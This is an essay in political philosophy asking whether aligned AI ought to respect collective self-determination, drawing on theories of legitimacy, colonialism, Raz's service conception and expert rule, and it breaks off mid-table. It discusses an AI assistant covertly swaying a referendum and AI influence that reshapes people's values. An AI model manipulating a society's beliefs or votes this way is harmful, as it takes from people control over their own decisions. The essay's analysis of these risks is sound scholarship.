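# Should aligned AI respect collective self-determination when it influences societies?

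## What it means for AI to influence a society, and why legitimacy is a separate question from alignment

Collective self-determination means that a group sets and pursues its own shared aims through institutions it controls. International law treats it as a right. In the words of the two human rights covenants of 1966, "all peoples have the right of self-determination" (quoted in Stilz 2015, *Decolonization and Self-Determination*). Peoples have mostly invoked that right against empires and occupying armies.

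AI systems answer voters' questions, rank what people read and help officials decide who gets a benefit or a visa. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses that term for automated systems that some people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Whoever runs such a system can change what a society believes and decides without occupying territory or passing a law. Sometimes the change will benefit people, and it is a difficult question whether the society can still have a complaint when it does.

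### Peoples and how they determine themselves

A people is a group with a claim to govern itself, and it need not be a state's whole population. Theorists disagree about which groups have that claim. In *Self-Determination for National Minorities*, Patten (2015) describes three answers. Statists say the "self" is the state, and outsiders' main duty is to keep out of its affairs. Democrats say it is the citizens, who need both freedom from intervention and institutions through which they can shape their common life. Nationalists say it is a social or cultural group with its own sense of national identity, such as the Scots or the Quebecois. Patten holds a moderate nationalist view, on which such a group needs real autonomy inside a state but does not need a state of its own.

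Stilz holds that willing political cooperation, rather than a common culture, makes a group a people, so the citizens of Belgium, India or Canada can count as one people despite their several national cultures. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, a later chapter by Stilz, describes such citizens as sharing a political will, meaning that they intend to cooperate in a political enterprise and endorse common policies about how to run it. The group determines itself when its institutions robustly match that will and its members can deliberate freely, even if they don't agree with every decision. Stilz compares this to a university department, where a professor who often loses votes on hiring would still feel disrespected if the dean overruled the department, even to appoint the professor's own favorite.

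A properly counted vote is therefore not enough to make a decision legitimate. Stilz imagines that the United States had annexed its occupation zone in Germany after 1945 and justified this by a referendum in which Germans and Americans all had equal votes. The Americans, as the majority, would have won. Stilz argues that the annexation would still have been illegitimate, because majority rule cannot by itself show that the majority and the minority belong in one electorate.

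The shared will also has to be the people's own. In the 2015 article, Stilz holds that support that comes from fear or indoctrination "carries no moral weight". This condition matters a good deal for AI because a system that millions consult can change what a people wants, rather than override it as a foreign army does. The institutions may then match the altered will perfectly.

### A referendum with one adviser

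Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum, and six million of them consult the same AI assistant. The company that runs the assistant can change its instructions overnight. In practice, system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model, may change rapidly, and some companies keep theirs secret, according to an article in Lawfare. Without the assistant's advice, No would win by 5,050,000 votes to 4,950,000. The advice moves 120,000 users from No to Yes, so Yes wins with 5,070,000 votes, and the outcome makes people better off.

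The advice changes the vote of one user in fifty. Even 50,001 switches, less than 1% of users, would have been enough to change the result, since each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. Lazar describes the general pattern, in which an agent who can shift each member of an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a percent has little power over any one voter but may have a great deal over the electorate. Such votes may also become more common. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) argues that generative AI makes citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent by automating the drafting of laws and helping campaigns mobilize supporters.

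The example leaves open whether the advice was accurate, whether the operator wanted Yes to win, whether users knew who had written the instructions, and whether the country could easily reverse the result.

### Influence, interference and power

From here on, "influence" means any effect on what members of a society believe, want or decide, whether or not that effect is wrong. A good newspaper influences its readers in this sense, and the assistant influenced the 120,000 no matter what it told them.

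Interference is narrower than influence. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) lists four ways an agent can interfere with another person's choice among options: removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Closing the polling stations in No districts would remove an option. A fine for voting No would replace the option of voting No for free with a costlier one. The assistant would misrepresent an option if it falsely told users that the measure cut a tax. An accurate argument for Yes does not interfere in any of these ways.

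The border is less clear than those cases suggest, because Pettit counts manipulating a person's understanding of an option as misrepresentation. An assistant could output only true statements and still mislead a user through the choice of which to put first. Someone has to make that choice, and as Lazar notes of search engines during the COVID-19 pandemic, there is no neutral way to select information for people who deeply disagree about which information matters.

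Coercion is interference by force or threat, whereas an agent controls a decision when it can determine its outcome. If the operator could reliably pick the winner of the referendum by rewording the assistant's instructions, it would control the result without threatening any voters. It is also not obvious that an AI's design can coerce the people who use it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, list this as one of the things that anyone who objects to AI on grounds of coercion still has to show.

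Political theorists also use "power" in two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces through the literature. "Power to" is an ability to act, the sense in which Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt wrote about power. "Power over" is a relation between agents, usually defined by Robert Dahl's formula: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The assistant gives a voter the power to understand a long legal text without paying a lawyer, and it also gives the operator power over that voter. Lazar treats "power to" mainly as a matter of fair distribution, since more ability to do harmless things is good and the problem is who gets it. "Power over" raises objections that are separate from how power is distributed.

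Influence works by changing people's prospects, options, or beliefs and desires. Lazar measures it by degree (how large the effect is), scope (how much of a person's life it touches) and concentration (how many people one agent can affect). In the referendum, the concentration is extreme even though the degree is slight for almost everyone.

An agent can also have power over someone without using it. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses to allow it, so the worker speaks only with the employer's permission. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the agent uses it. Power is unchecked when those subject to it cannot control or effectively contest it. An operator that never changes the assistant's instructions may still have this kind of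 power, depending on what checks it faces.

According to Lazar, whether the operator or the AI holds the power depends on who has effective control. If the people who deploy a system can direct what it does, they hold the power and the system is their tool. But if its behavior comes from its own learning, at a speed and scale they cannot manage, the system may hold power itself. The overnight change of instructions suggests that the operator holds the power. However, instructions don't determine everything a trained model will tell six million people, so the operator and the AI could each hold some of it.

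### Aligned with whom?

An aligned AI reliably pursues the aims that somebody meant it to have. A complete definition must also specify whose aims these are and what kind of aims they are. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions from AI that follows their intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. These differ even in ordinary cases. For example, a voter might ask an AI assistant for the best arguments against a ballot measure (the instruction) in order to understand both sides (the intention), while standing to gain if the measure passes (the interest).

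*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI, its user, its developer and society. Alignment can fail when the AI favors one party at another's expense, such as when a developer manipulates users for its own ends or a user uses the AI to dominate other people.

The assistant in the referendum could serve any of four targets. It could serve its users, helping each of them work out which vote fits their own values. It could serve the operator, which would profit from a Yes, or the government that proposed the measure. Or it could serve human welfare in general, and recommend Yes because Yes will do the most good. In each case the assistant could be perfectly aligned and produce the same 120,000 switches, so knowing that it hit its target doesn't tell us who was entitled to set a target for the electorate.

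Alignment with users addresses the worry that the advice serves someone else, since each voter who consults the assistant gets the help they asked for. But the result binds ten million people, four million of whom never consulted the assistant, and the operator can still change its instructions at any time. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes the point about the operator in general terms, arguing that work on the AI's behavior alone does not address the developer's choices.

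Aligning the assistant with humanity doesn't help much either. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the more people one includes, the fewer preferences they all share, until effectively none remain. Someone has to choose among conflicting values or a procedure for negotiating between them.

The constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models shows how one developer handles this in practice. It names three "principals" whom Claude should help: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. It also includes a safeguard for everyone else, which constrains the model's aims. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the instruction that Claude refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights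 and Oversight*, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, objects that Anthropic promises Claude will mean well but gives users no way to object if it doesn't.

Steingrüber and Baum usefully distinguish two problems. The technical problem of alignment is how to make an AI follow given constraints. The normative problem is what the constraints should be, which can be left to experts or to the people affected. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that the leading training methods fail to provide political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree. These methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and constitutional AI, which trains it on written principles. Steingrüber and Baum think this criticism is misplaced, because both methods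 address the technical problem and are compatible with either way of choosing the constraints. Even if they are right, training a model successfully does not show that the developer was entitled to choose its principles.

### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the standing to exercise power over others, which is different from exercising it well. The underlying question, as Bagg and Knight (2014) put it in *Legitimacy*, is why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do.

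The word "legitimacy" also has a descriptive sense. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if its subjects believed in its authority. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, follows this tradition in separating legitimacy from alignment. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives, while legitimacy concerns "by what right" anyone sets and enforces them, and whether the public accepts the answer. A perfectly benevolent AI could therefore still face a legitimacy crisis. The distinction also applies to legitimacy in the normative sense, but the evidence for it transfers less easily. Public anger at social media companies shows that people doubted the companies' right to rule online speech, but not that they were correct to doubt it. Nor would public contentment show that a company had the right.

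The argument for separating legitimacy, in the normative sense, from alignment is that ruling well is different from having the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports Pettit's view that a state is just if the order it imposes promotes freedom from domination for all its citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can be either one without the other. Lazar asks of any power what it is for, how it is exercised, and who holds it. During the pandemic, Google and Apple built the Bluetooth system that contact-tracing apps on their phones needed to work, and they chose a decentralized design that protected privacy but could not assist manual contact tracing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar still objects to who made the decision, because it belonged to the public health authorities of democracies.

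Not everyone would separate the questions so sharply. On Joseph Raz's account, which the same encyclopedia entry summarizes, an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. Legitimacy then depends largely on good performance. An assistant offers advice rather than directives, so the account doesn't apply directly to the referendum, but it suggests how an AI might earn authority by being reliably right. Steingrüber and Baum argue that certainty about what an AI ought to do would be justification enough, and that political authorization matters because we lack that certainty. Lazar, by contrast, holds that the objection to some people's power over others persists even when they use it for noble ends. The good they do might outweigh the objection, but only proper procedures and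 proper authority can fully remove it.

The referendum bears directly on this dispute, because its outcome is good by stipulation. Three tests give competing accounts of what else, if anything, matters:

- **The welfare test:** influence is legitimate if it leaves people at least as well off as the available alternatives would.
- **The non-domination test:** influence is legitimate only if those subject to it control the power behind it.
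- **The relational autonomy test:** influence is legitimate only if it preserves a people's ability to form, revise and negotiate its aims.

Passing the welfare test is supposed to be sufficient for legitimacy, while non-domination and relational autonomy are necessary conditions. Influence that fails either of these two conditions is illegitimate however much good it does, and influence that meets both might still be open to other objections.

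## Why benevolent foreign rule seems wrong

A counterexample to the welfare test would be a power that people can rightly object to even though it leaves them at least as well off as the alternatives would. Foreign rule is the usual candidate. Suppose a foreign state takes over a people without their consent but governs them well. It protects everyone's basic rights, runs honest courts and doesn't plunder the country. Many people think the takeover is still wrong, but it is hard to explain why.

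No actual empire fits this description. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold of Belgium privately owned, officials held families hostage until the men brought in their quota of wild rubber. As Stilz recounts, up to half of the inhabitants died. Cruelty on that scale is reason enough to end a government, so the thought experiment excludes it to isolate any remaining objection. Colonial powers did sometimes claim to rule for their subjects' good. The United States said it occupied the Philippines for the happiness of Filipinos. From 1919, the League of Nations required annual reports from the powers that ruled its mandates, and it publicized abuses. Many reformers of the period wanted better colonial government but did not question whether it should exist.

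### Three explanations of decolonization

Stilz starts from a judgment that most people share, that decolonization was morally required, and asks which theory best explains it.

One explanation is that colonial governments were unjust. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that a state may rule a population if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights and respects those rights in the process. On his view, a group gains a right of self-determination only against a government that persists in serious injustice. This explains why Leopold's rule of the Congo was wrong. But a reformed colonial government could meet Buchanan's standard, and its subjects would then have no claim to independence. Buchanan adds that a state is illegitimate if it was created by unjustly destroying a legitimate one. Stilz replies that this rule doesn't follow from a concern for human rights, and that many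 precolonial governments would not have met Buchanan's criteria for legitimacy anyway. Stilz thinks the underlying mistake is to treat citizens only as "takers" who benefit from institutions, when they are also "makers" with an interest in deciding together how to order their common life.

Another explanation is that colonial subjects had no vote. This explanation gives weight to self-rule, but Stilz offers a counterexample. Suppose that in 2011 France had overthrown Muammar Qaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and given Libyans the same rights as other French citizens. The Libyans, about 6 million people in a state of 72 million, might still prefer a country of their own. Their complaint would be that they never had a separate say on whether to join, not that their votes count for too little, since a voter in Germany or the United States has just as small a chance of deciding an election.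 A right to vote doesn't settle who should vote together, which was also the problem with the imagined referendum in occupied Germany.

Two historical cases come close to the Libyan one. Ireland elected members of the British Parliament from 1801 until its independence in 1922, and France gave Algerian men and women full citizenship in the 1950s, yet both independence movements are widely considered just. These cases are weaker evidence, however, because the Irish and the Algerians could also object to a long history of mistreatment.

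Stilz therefore prefers an associative view, on which decolonization was required because colonized peoples could not affirm the institutions their rulers had imposed. On this view, a state's claim to rule a population depends on its protecting basic rights, including security, subsistence and the freedom to form and express political opinions. It also depends on its citizens, by and large, actually affirming their cooperation with one another. Stilz reasons that members keep a state going by obeying the law, paying taxes, voting and working with officials. When they do this willingly, the institutions are partly their own creation and have a value for them beyond the services they provide. A government also needs less force when its citizens cooperate willingly.

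Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a state to his relationship with a life insurance company. Someone with that attitude would lose nothing if another state took over and governed equally well. Stilz thinks most citizens are different. If Argentina annexed Brazil, a tourist there would have no reason to care beyond having new laws to follow, but a Brazilian who valued the shared project would care a great deal.

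The argument therefore depends on what people actually value. Stilz concedes that if most people were like Einstein, the objections to a reformed empire would be much weaker, but predicts that most would protest strongly against even a benevolent annexation. That prediction seems likely to be right.

A people may also come to affirm foreign rule long after it was imposed. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Discrimination against Hawaiians gradually eased, and more than nine in ten voters supported statehood in a referendum. Stilz concludes that any reason to restore Hawaii's independence had lapsed. On this view, the objection to foreign rule holds only while the people remain alienated, so a conqueror who governs well for long enough may overcome it. But not every people will come to accept foreign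 rule. Stilz compares some former colonies to the wife of a reformed alcoholic, who may reasonably want to leave however well her husband now behaves.

Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, doubts that this position is stable. If a people is whichever group affirms its government, the theory becomes a form of voluntarism, in which political authority depends on what its subjects happen to will. If something else holds the group together, it is most likely a shared culture, and the theory becomes the nationalism that Stilz rejects. Stilz partly accepts the voluntarist consequence, granting that persistently alienated Scots or Quebecois would have some claim to redraw boundaries even without a history of oppression. Their claim would be weaker than that of former colonies, and federalism or devolution might satisfy it.

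### Sweden takes over Canada

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, Ypi argues that the wrong lies in the relation between colonizer and colonized, because colonial rule denies its subjects equal and reciprocal terms of association. Colonial rule always violates this standard in how its rules are made, because one side imposes them, and usually in their content too.

Ypi compares benign colonialism to a forced marriage. Suppose your parents marry you to a domineering drunk, then regret it, end the marriage and force you to marry someone richer, kinder and better regarded. The new husband is an improvement, but you still had no say in whom you married. Likewise, when a foreign power replaces a bad local government with a better one, the people still have no say in who governs them.

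A signed treaty doesn't necessarily make foreign rule acceptable. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the basis of British rule in New Zealand, Maori chiefs ceded all the rights and powers of sovereignty. In the Maori text, they gave up government over their land but kept the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship, which Ypi thinks is very close to sovereignty. Consent is only a rough guide to what a group wills, and it counts for little if one side has deceived the other.

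Valentini's *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* gives two examples that clarify this view. In one, Sweden peacefully takes over Canada without negotiating with the Canadians or their representatives. The Canadians never consented, but they keep their civil liberties and social services and have an equal part in the decisions of the new, larger state. In the other, a man freely consents to become the slave of a fully benevolent master. He is no worse off for it, but he lacks equality because every decision ultimately lies with the master. If both arrangements are objectionable, then good treatment isn't enough to make power legitimate, and adding consent isn't always enough either.

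Valentini constructs these cases on Ypi's behalf, then argues that the view behind them fails because it can't explain well whom Sweden has wronged. One possible answer is each individual Canadian, whose consent Sweden lacked. But a police officer who stops an assault doesn't need the attacker's consent, and most Swedes never consented to the government of Sweden. If a government had to match the will of every member, Sweden would be guilty of colonial wrongdoing at home if even a few Swedes were anarchists.

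The other possibility is that the complaint belongs to Canada itself, as a collective agent with its own will. But then a tyranny would also have a complaint when outsiders took it over, even if its subjects welcomed them. Valentini rejects this on the grounds that groups matter only through what they do for individuals. One could instead limit the complaint to reasonably just groups. Canada would then qualify, but many of the societies that Europeans colonized probably would not (nor, Valentini adds, would their colonizers), so this could not be a wrong that all colonialism shares.

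Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, replies that colonialism wrongs both the group and its members. Suppose a couple disagree about how to raise their children, and an outsider forces them to do what the husband wanted. The outsider still wrongs the husband, because he had an interest in the two of them deciding together. Citizens can have the same interest in deciding together, even if they never consented to their political community and disagree with its decisions. This seems to me the right kind of answer to Valentini's dilemma, though it narrows the complaint. Renzo accepts that French citizens with no commitment to deciding things with other citizens would not suffer this particular wrong if someone colonized France.

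### Colonialism and annexation

Renzo also objects to Ypi's view, but it needs some repair before we consider his objection. If colonial rule were wrong simply because people hadn't consented to it, French rule would have wronged the French as much as it wronged the Algerians. On a better version of the view, colonial rule is wrong because it subjects people to an authority against their will. Most French citizens support their political institutions, whereas most Algerians rejected membership in the French state.

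But the repaired version also fits Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Renzo regards the annexation as involuntary because the referendum took place under Russian military control and its results were unreliable, yet he notes that commentators did not call it colonialism. An account based on subjection against one's will therefore cannot distinguish colonialism from forcible annexation or explain what is distinctively wrong with colonialism.

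Renzo's own account relies on a comparison with individuals. An annexed people is like a person in a coma, who cannot act at all, because it stops existing as a separate political agent and its members become part of another one. A colonized people is like a person under hypnosis, who still acts, although someone else is at least partly the author of what they do. The colonized still pay taxes, staff offices and perhaps pass local laws, but the colonizer's will shapes what they decide. Renzo adds that rule counts as colonial only if the colonizer does this by exercising legal authority. A foreign state that subjected a people's will to its own by regularly bribing a president or rigging elections would not be a colonial ruler.

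None of this makes annexation acceptable, since putting someone in a coma is hardly better than hypnotizing them. The argument casts doubt on Ypi's claim to have found a wrong that sets colonialism apart, but it doesn't settle whether good government can excuse either kind of takeover. The Canadian and Libyan examples are both annexations under Renzo's classification.

The hypnosis comparison does raise a problem for the Hawaiian case. In nineteenth-century Senegal, France gave political rights to Africans who adopted French language, customs and values. Renzo counts this as a further form of subjection, because France had shaped the people whose opinions it then agreed to hear. A foreign government that runs the schools for decades will also influence whether the next generation affirms its rule. Stilz's requirement of free speech and conscience rules out crude indoctrination, but it may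 not distinguish affirmation that a people reached freely from affirmation that a kind and competent ruler cultivated.

### The case that only the effects are wrong

Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, thinks all of these theories are mistaken to look for a wrong in colonialism beyond its effects. In Weltman's view, colonialism is wrong, when it is wrong, because of what it causes: massacre, famine, slavery, exploitation and a global hierarchy that outlasted the empires. These effects are terrible enough to condemn every colonial project in history without a further principle. A takeover that had none of them would not be objectionable in principle. This is a version of the unjust-government explanation that Stilz rejects, and Weltman defends it from cosmopolitan premises, on which everyone's interests count equally and borders have no basic moral importance.

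Against Ypi, Weltman argues that equality and reciprocity don't explain what is wrong with benevolent colonialism. A colonizer could impose perfectly equal institutions, so the only wrong common to every case is the imposition itself. Similarly, in the marriage analogy, we object to the forcing, whatever the husband is like. Yet ordinary states also impose their laws on people who never agreed to them. To explain why imposition by foreigners is different, Ypi has to assume that a group has a right to choose its political associations, which is a strong right to self-determination that Ypi's account was meant to do without.

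According to Weltman, a right to self-determination strong enough to forbid benevolent colonialism would also let rich countries turn away most immigrants and refuse to share their wealth with the global poor. It would let a wealthy region secede to escape taxes, and let Quebec leave Canada over the opposition of First Nations who fear they would fare worse in an independent Quebec. Anyone who finds these results unacceptable has a reason to doubt the right, even if it seems attractive when applied to colonies.

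Weltman also imagines cases in which a takeover seems acceptable. Afghans fleeing a famine claim part of Colorado to grow food, and set up a democracy there that respects everyone's rights. An international coalition invades the United States to stop a genocide. Canada annexes the United States without bloodshed and brings universal health care and better gun laws. Weltman points out that Stilz doesn't think foreign rule is always wrong either. She allows temporary foreign rule over a people who cannot yet sustain minimally just institutions, though preferably under an impartial international body and only until they can govern themselves.

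Sweden still seems to wrong Canada. Valentini sketches how one might explain this intuition away. Real takeovers are nearly always violent and predatory, so a blanket rule against them is good policy, and we have formed our moral intuitions from real cases. When we imagine a takeover that harms nobody, we mistakenly object out of habit. Weltman similarly suggests that if we could set aside the feelings that actual colonialism rightly provokes, we should not be surprised if what remained was innocuous.

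The famine and genocide cases don't show much, because an emergency can justify an act that still wrongs someone. A starving hiker may break into a cabin for food and still owe the owner an apology and payment for the door. The Canadian annexation of the United States is a better test because it involves no emergency, but Weltman mostly reports what the theory implies about it, which will not persuade readers who find the annexation objectionable.

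The debunking explanation is more serious, since nobody has experience of a harmless conquest. But it may discredit too many judgments. Our judgments about slavery also come from a history of cruel masters, so by the same reasoning we would have to dismiss our objection to the benevolent master and the consenting slave. Valentini also admits that some readers will remain uneasy about Sweden even when they accept the case as described.

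Weltman cites the Indian National Congress's 1930 declaration of complete self-rule as evidence that opponents of empire argued from its effects. Most of the text does list economic and cultural damage done by Britain, but the quoted passage begins with the charge that Britain had "deprived the Indian people of their freedom" and presents exploitation as a further charge.

### What the thought experiment can prove

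Defenders of the welfare test must hold that the intuition is mistaken in the stipulated case. They also need a measure of welfare that excludes self-rule. If Canadians' lives go worse just because they no longer govern themselves, then Sweden has not left them as well off as before, and the takeover fails the welfare test too. Choosing a measure requires general theories of welfare and authority, which the thought experiment does not provide.

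Their opponents have to show that people have an interest in governing themselves even when someone else would govern them just as well. Stilz bases this interest on affirming a shared project, and Renzo bases it on deciding together. Valentini suggests it could also be an interest in not being treated in ways that one's own society considers disrespectful. Skipping a queue in Britain is disrespectful because of the norms people there accept, and ignoring a reasonably just country's accepted decision-making procedures might be disrespectful for the same reason.

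If that interest exists, the welfare test fails, because good results are not enough to make rule legitimate. But self-determination may still not outweigh welfare when the two conflict. Ypi explicitly leaves open whether better institutions could offset the wrong of imposing them, and Stilz gives basic rights priority over affirmation. Whether a people has a right to do wrong, and so may insist on governing itself unjustly, is a separate question.

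The thought experiment also doesn't isolate what is missing from benevolent foreign rule, because several things are missing at once. Sweden acts without the Canadians' consent, probably against their will, and with a power they could not resist. Gadomski's *Migration and the Point of Self-Determination* emphasizes the last of these. Drawing on Adom Getachew's history of anticolonial thought in Africa and the Caribbean, Gadomski argues that self-determination is fundamentally a claim against hierarchy between groups. Besides independence, anticolonial leaders pursued regional federations, economic power and a more equal voice in international bodies. An advantage of this reading is that it doesn't require a large and divided population to have a single collective will, which Gadomski doubts is possible.

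These differences affect which real cases count as colonial injustice. The residents of Guadeloupe and Martinique, former French colonies in the Caribbean, are French citizens with full legal and political rights and representatives in both houses of the French parliament. Ypi holds that they suffer no colonial injustice today. On Stilz's view, one would first have to ask whether the islanders affirm their union with France, because equal rights alone would not settle the matter.

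## The welfare test: is influence legitimate if it makes people better off?

The welfare test has able defenders, and it is appealing because what a government does to people's lives seems to matter more than who runs it. But anyone who thinks Sweden would wrong Canada by taking it over and governing it well already has a reason to reject the test. Applying the test also requires choosing a theory of welfare, a baseline for comparison and a way of adding up gains and losses, and each choice can reverse the result.

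In the referendum example, an AI assistant's advice moved 120,000 voters and turned a No into a Yes. Suppose the measure closes small rural hospitals and spends the money on larger ones in the cities. In hedonist theories, welfare depends only on pleasure and pain. In preference theories, it depends on how far people get what they want, and in objective theories, it depends on goods such as health and friendship, whether or not people want them. If rural patients live longer under the new system but hate it, the theories may imply different answers about whether the patients are better off.

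Now suppose a measure gives eight million voters one unit of welfare each and takes three units from each of two million others. Total welfare rises by two million units, so the measure passes a test that counts only the total. It fails a test that allows no one to lose, but so would almost every law. Many people would prefer a test in between that gives extra weight to the badly off, and the result would then depend on how much extra weight they get.

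The baseline could be what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, or the best thing anyone could have done instead. A measure worth two million units of welfare is better than doing nothing, but it falls short of the second baseline if another measure would have been worth three million. *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (Arneson, 2019) applies this more demanding baseline to whole systems of government. On this view, called instrumentalism, a society ought to have whichever feasible system would have the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles that could count rights or equality as well as welfare. A system with miserable results could still be the right one if every alternative were worse.

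"Feasible" here can mean any system that enough people could install if someone convinced them to, or only those that people would support given their current beliefs. An AI that can change beliefs on a large scale can change which alternatives are feasible in the second sense, and so change the baseline for judging its own influence.

### Authority as a service

Orders need more justification than advice because they are meant to bind even people who disagree with them. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority can help people act on reasons they already have. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) sets out three conditions an authority must meet on this account.

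For Raz, a harbor master has authority over where captains anchor only if three conditions hold. Captains must avoid collisions better by following the orders than by relying on their own judgment (the normal justification thesis). The orders must rest on reasons the captains already have, such as safety, and not on what a dock owner has paid for (the dependence thesis). And anchoring in the right place must matter more than captains deciding for themselves (the independence condition). Because of this last condition, a harbor master who is an excellent judge of whom a captain should marry can still have no authority over that choice.

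When an order meets these conditions, it gives the captain both a reason to obey and a reason not to act on contrary considerations. The captain therefore shouldn't just add the order to the other considerations and weigh them all again.

The independence condition matters most for self-determination. If a people's choice of laws is more like choosing a spouse than choosing an anchorage, better guidance will not give an AI authority over that choice, and Raz's account will not support the welfare test. Raz bases the condition on the value of autonomy, which he regards as part of a good life. But he also thinks getting things right sometimes matters more than deciding for oneself, so the condition doesn't settle which political decisions a people must make for itself.

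Raz adds that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby finds this puzzling at first, because fear or manipulation can make people act as they have reason to, whatever they believe about the authority. Kirby answers that authority is supposed to help people who are using their own judgment, including about whom to obey. But Kirby also argues that this requirement conflicts with Raz's defense of governments that promote the good among citizens who have false beliefs about it.

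If the requirement stands, covert influence cannot be an exercise of legitimate authority, even if it steers everyone perfectly. A voter who doesn't know that the assistant has been instructed to favor Yes cannot judge whether to defer to the assistant on this measure.

### Does knowing best give anyone the right to rule?

Arneson imagines five strangers stranded high on a mountain, who have to rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers. The other two know nothing about mountains but demand an equal vote on the route. The experts are also stronger, and they force the novices to accept their decisions. Arneson sides with the experts, because he thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if their participation makes it worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm. The novices' votes would endanger everyone on the rope, so overruling them is not paternalism,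 and Arneson would let them climb down alone if they could. He reaches the same verdict when the mountain is so tall that the five spend their lives descending it, so his argument doesn't depend on the case being a brief emergency.

But the climbers all want to get down alive, so they agree on what a good decision is, and voters often don't. Some will want the hospital system that saves the most lives, while others will want every citizen to live within an hour of a hospital. Arneson admits that nobody knows how to write a neutral test of moral competence, as opposed to a test of knowledge about public affairs.

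The philosopher David Estlund thinks it is a mistake to infer a right to rule from knowing best, and he calls this the expert/boss fallacy. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about voters' ignorance, Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The argument needs a further premise, such as that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, few people would conclude that they may rule everyone else, and Estlund thinks the argument is no better for economists.

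Estlund proposes that expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including those with mistaken views, could accept the claim to expertise. He doubts that any claim to superior political knowledge would meet this standard. For example, educated voters might share a bias that no one has detected, and a citizen could reasonably worry about this even if no such bias existed.

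Caplan pointed out that majorities are bosses too. Estlund accepts this in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) and says that bosses can be legitimate, but not "because I know best". Caplan replied, also in Cato Unbound (2006), that "because I know best" is still a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that appealing to general acceptability looks close to a circular defense of democracy. His first point is fair against anyone who defends majority rule by numbers alone.

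Arneson agrees that expertise by itself gives no right to rule. He thinks the right depends on whether giving experts power would produce better results. One can then adapt Estlund's question and ask why the prospect of better results makes anyone boss. Arneson's best answer is a case in which refugees are drowning near a beach. The sunbathers have a duty to help, but only the few with lifeguard training can organize a rescue that works, so the others have to obey them. Their duty to obey comes from the duty to help that they already had. Arneson extends this reasoning to government. Anarchy is a disaster, so people have a duty to support a government that works, and if only an undemocratic one could work, they would have a duty to support that. He calls this condition a "big if".

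The argument is persuasive when people would fail to carry out an urgent duty unless they obeyed. It is much less persuasive for the hospital measure, because the country will still have a working government whichever way the vote goes.

*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) rejects rule by experts without relying on Estlund's requirement, which needs a principled line between reasonable and unreasonable views. Deferring to an expert is supposed to compensate for people's own unreliable judgment, but they gain nothing by it if identifying the expert is as hard for them as judging the issue. In a divided society, citizens may also have reason to trust different experts, so no single expert has authority over all of them.

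An AI might partly overcome this problem. Millions of people can check its answers to questions in medicine or tax law and build a shared record of its reliability. But a good record on tax law is weak evidence that it can judge how to weigh a rural patient's longer journey against a city patient's better care. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that because Raz's account relies on people being able to assess an authority's performance, the problem gets worse as the gap in ability widens, with superintelligence as the extreme case.

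### When influence changes the values that judge it

The calculation so far has assumed that people's values stay the same. Suppose an AI changes what a society cares about. Life under its influence scores 4 a year by the values people held before, and 9 by the values they come to hold. If the AI leaves them alone, life scores 6 by either set of values. The influence therefore fails the welfare test if we judge by the earlier values and passes if we judge by the later ones. Better measurement won't settle which values we should use.

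*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem formally. A Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI's choices, has a fixed reward function that scores each step. The paper instead lets the reward function depend on θ, a person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. The paper then compares eight objectives that the AI could pursue. The table applies these objectives to the example over two years, assuming that the influence changes people's values at the end of the first year and that their values would not have changed otherwise.

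| Objective | Values that judge each year | Influence vs. leaving alone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those people hold at the time | 4 + 9 = 13 vs. 12 | Influence |
| Final reward | Those people end up with | 18 vs. 12 | Influence |
| Initial reward | Those people started with | 8 vs. 12 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those people would have had without the AI | 8 vs. 12 | Leave alone |
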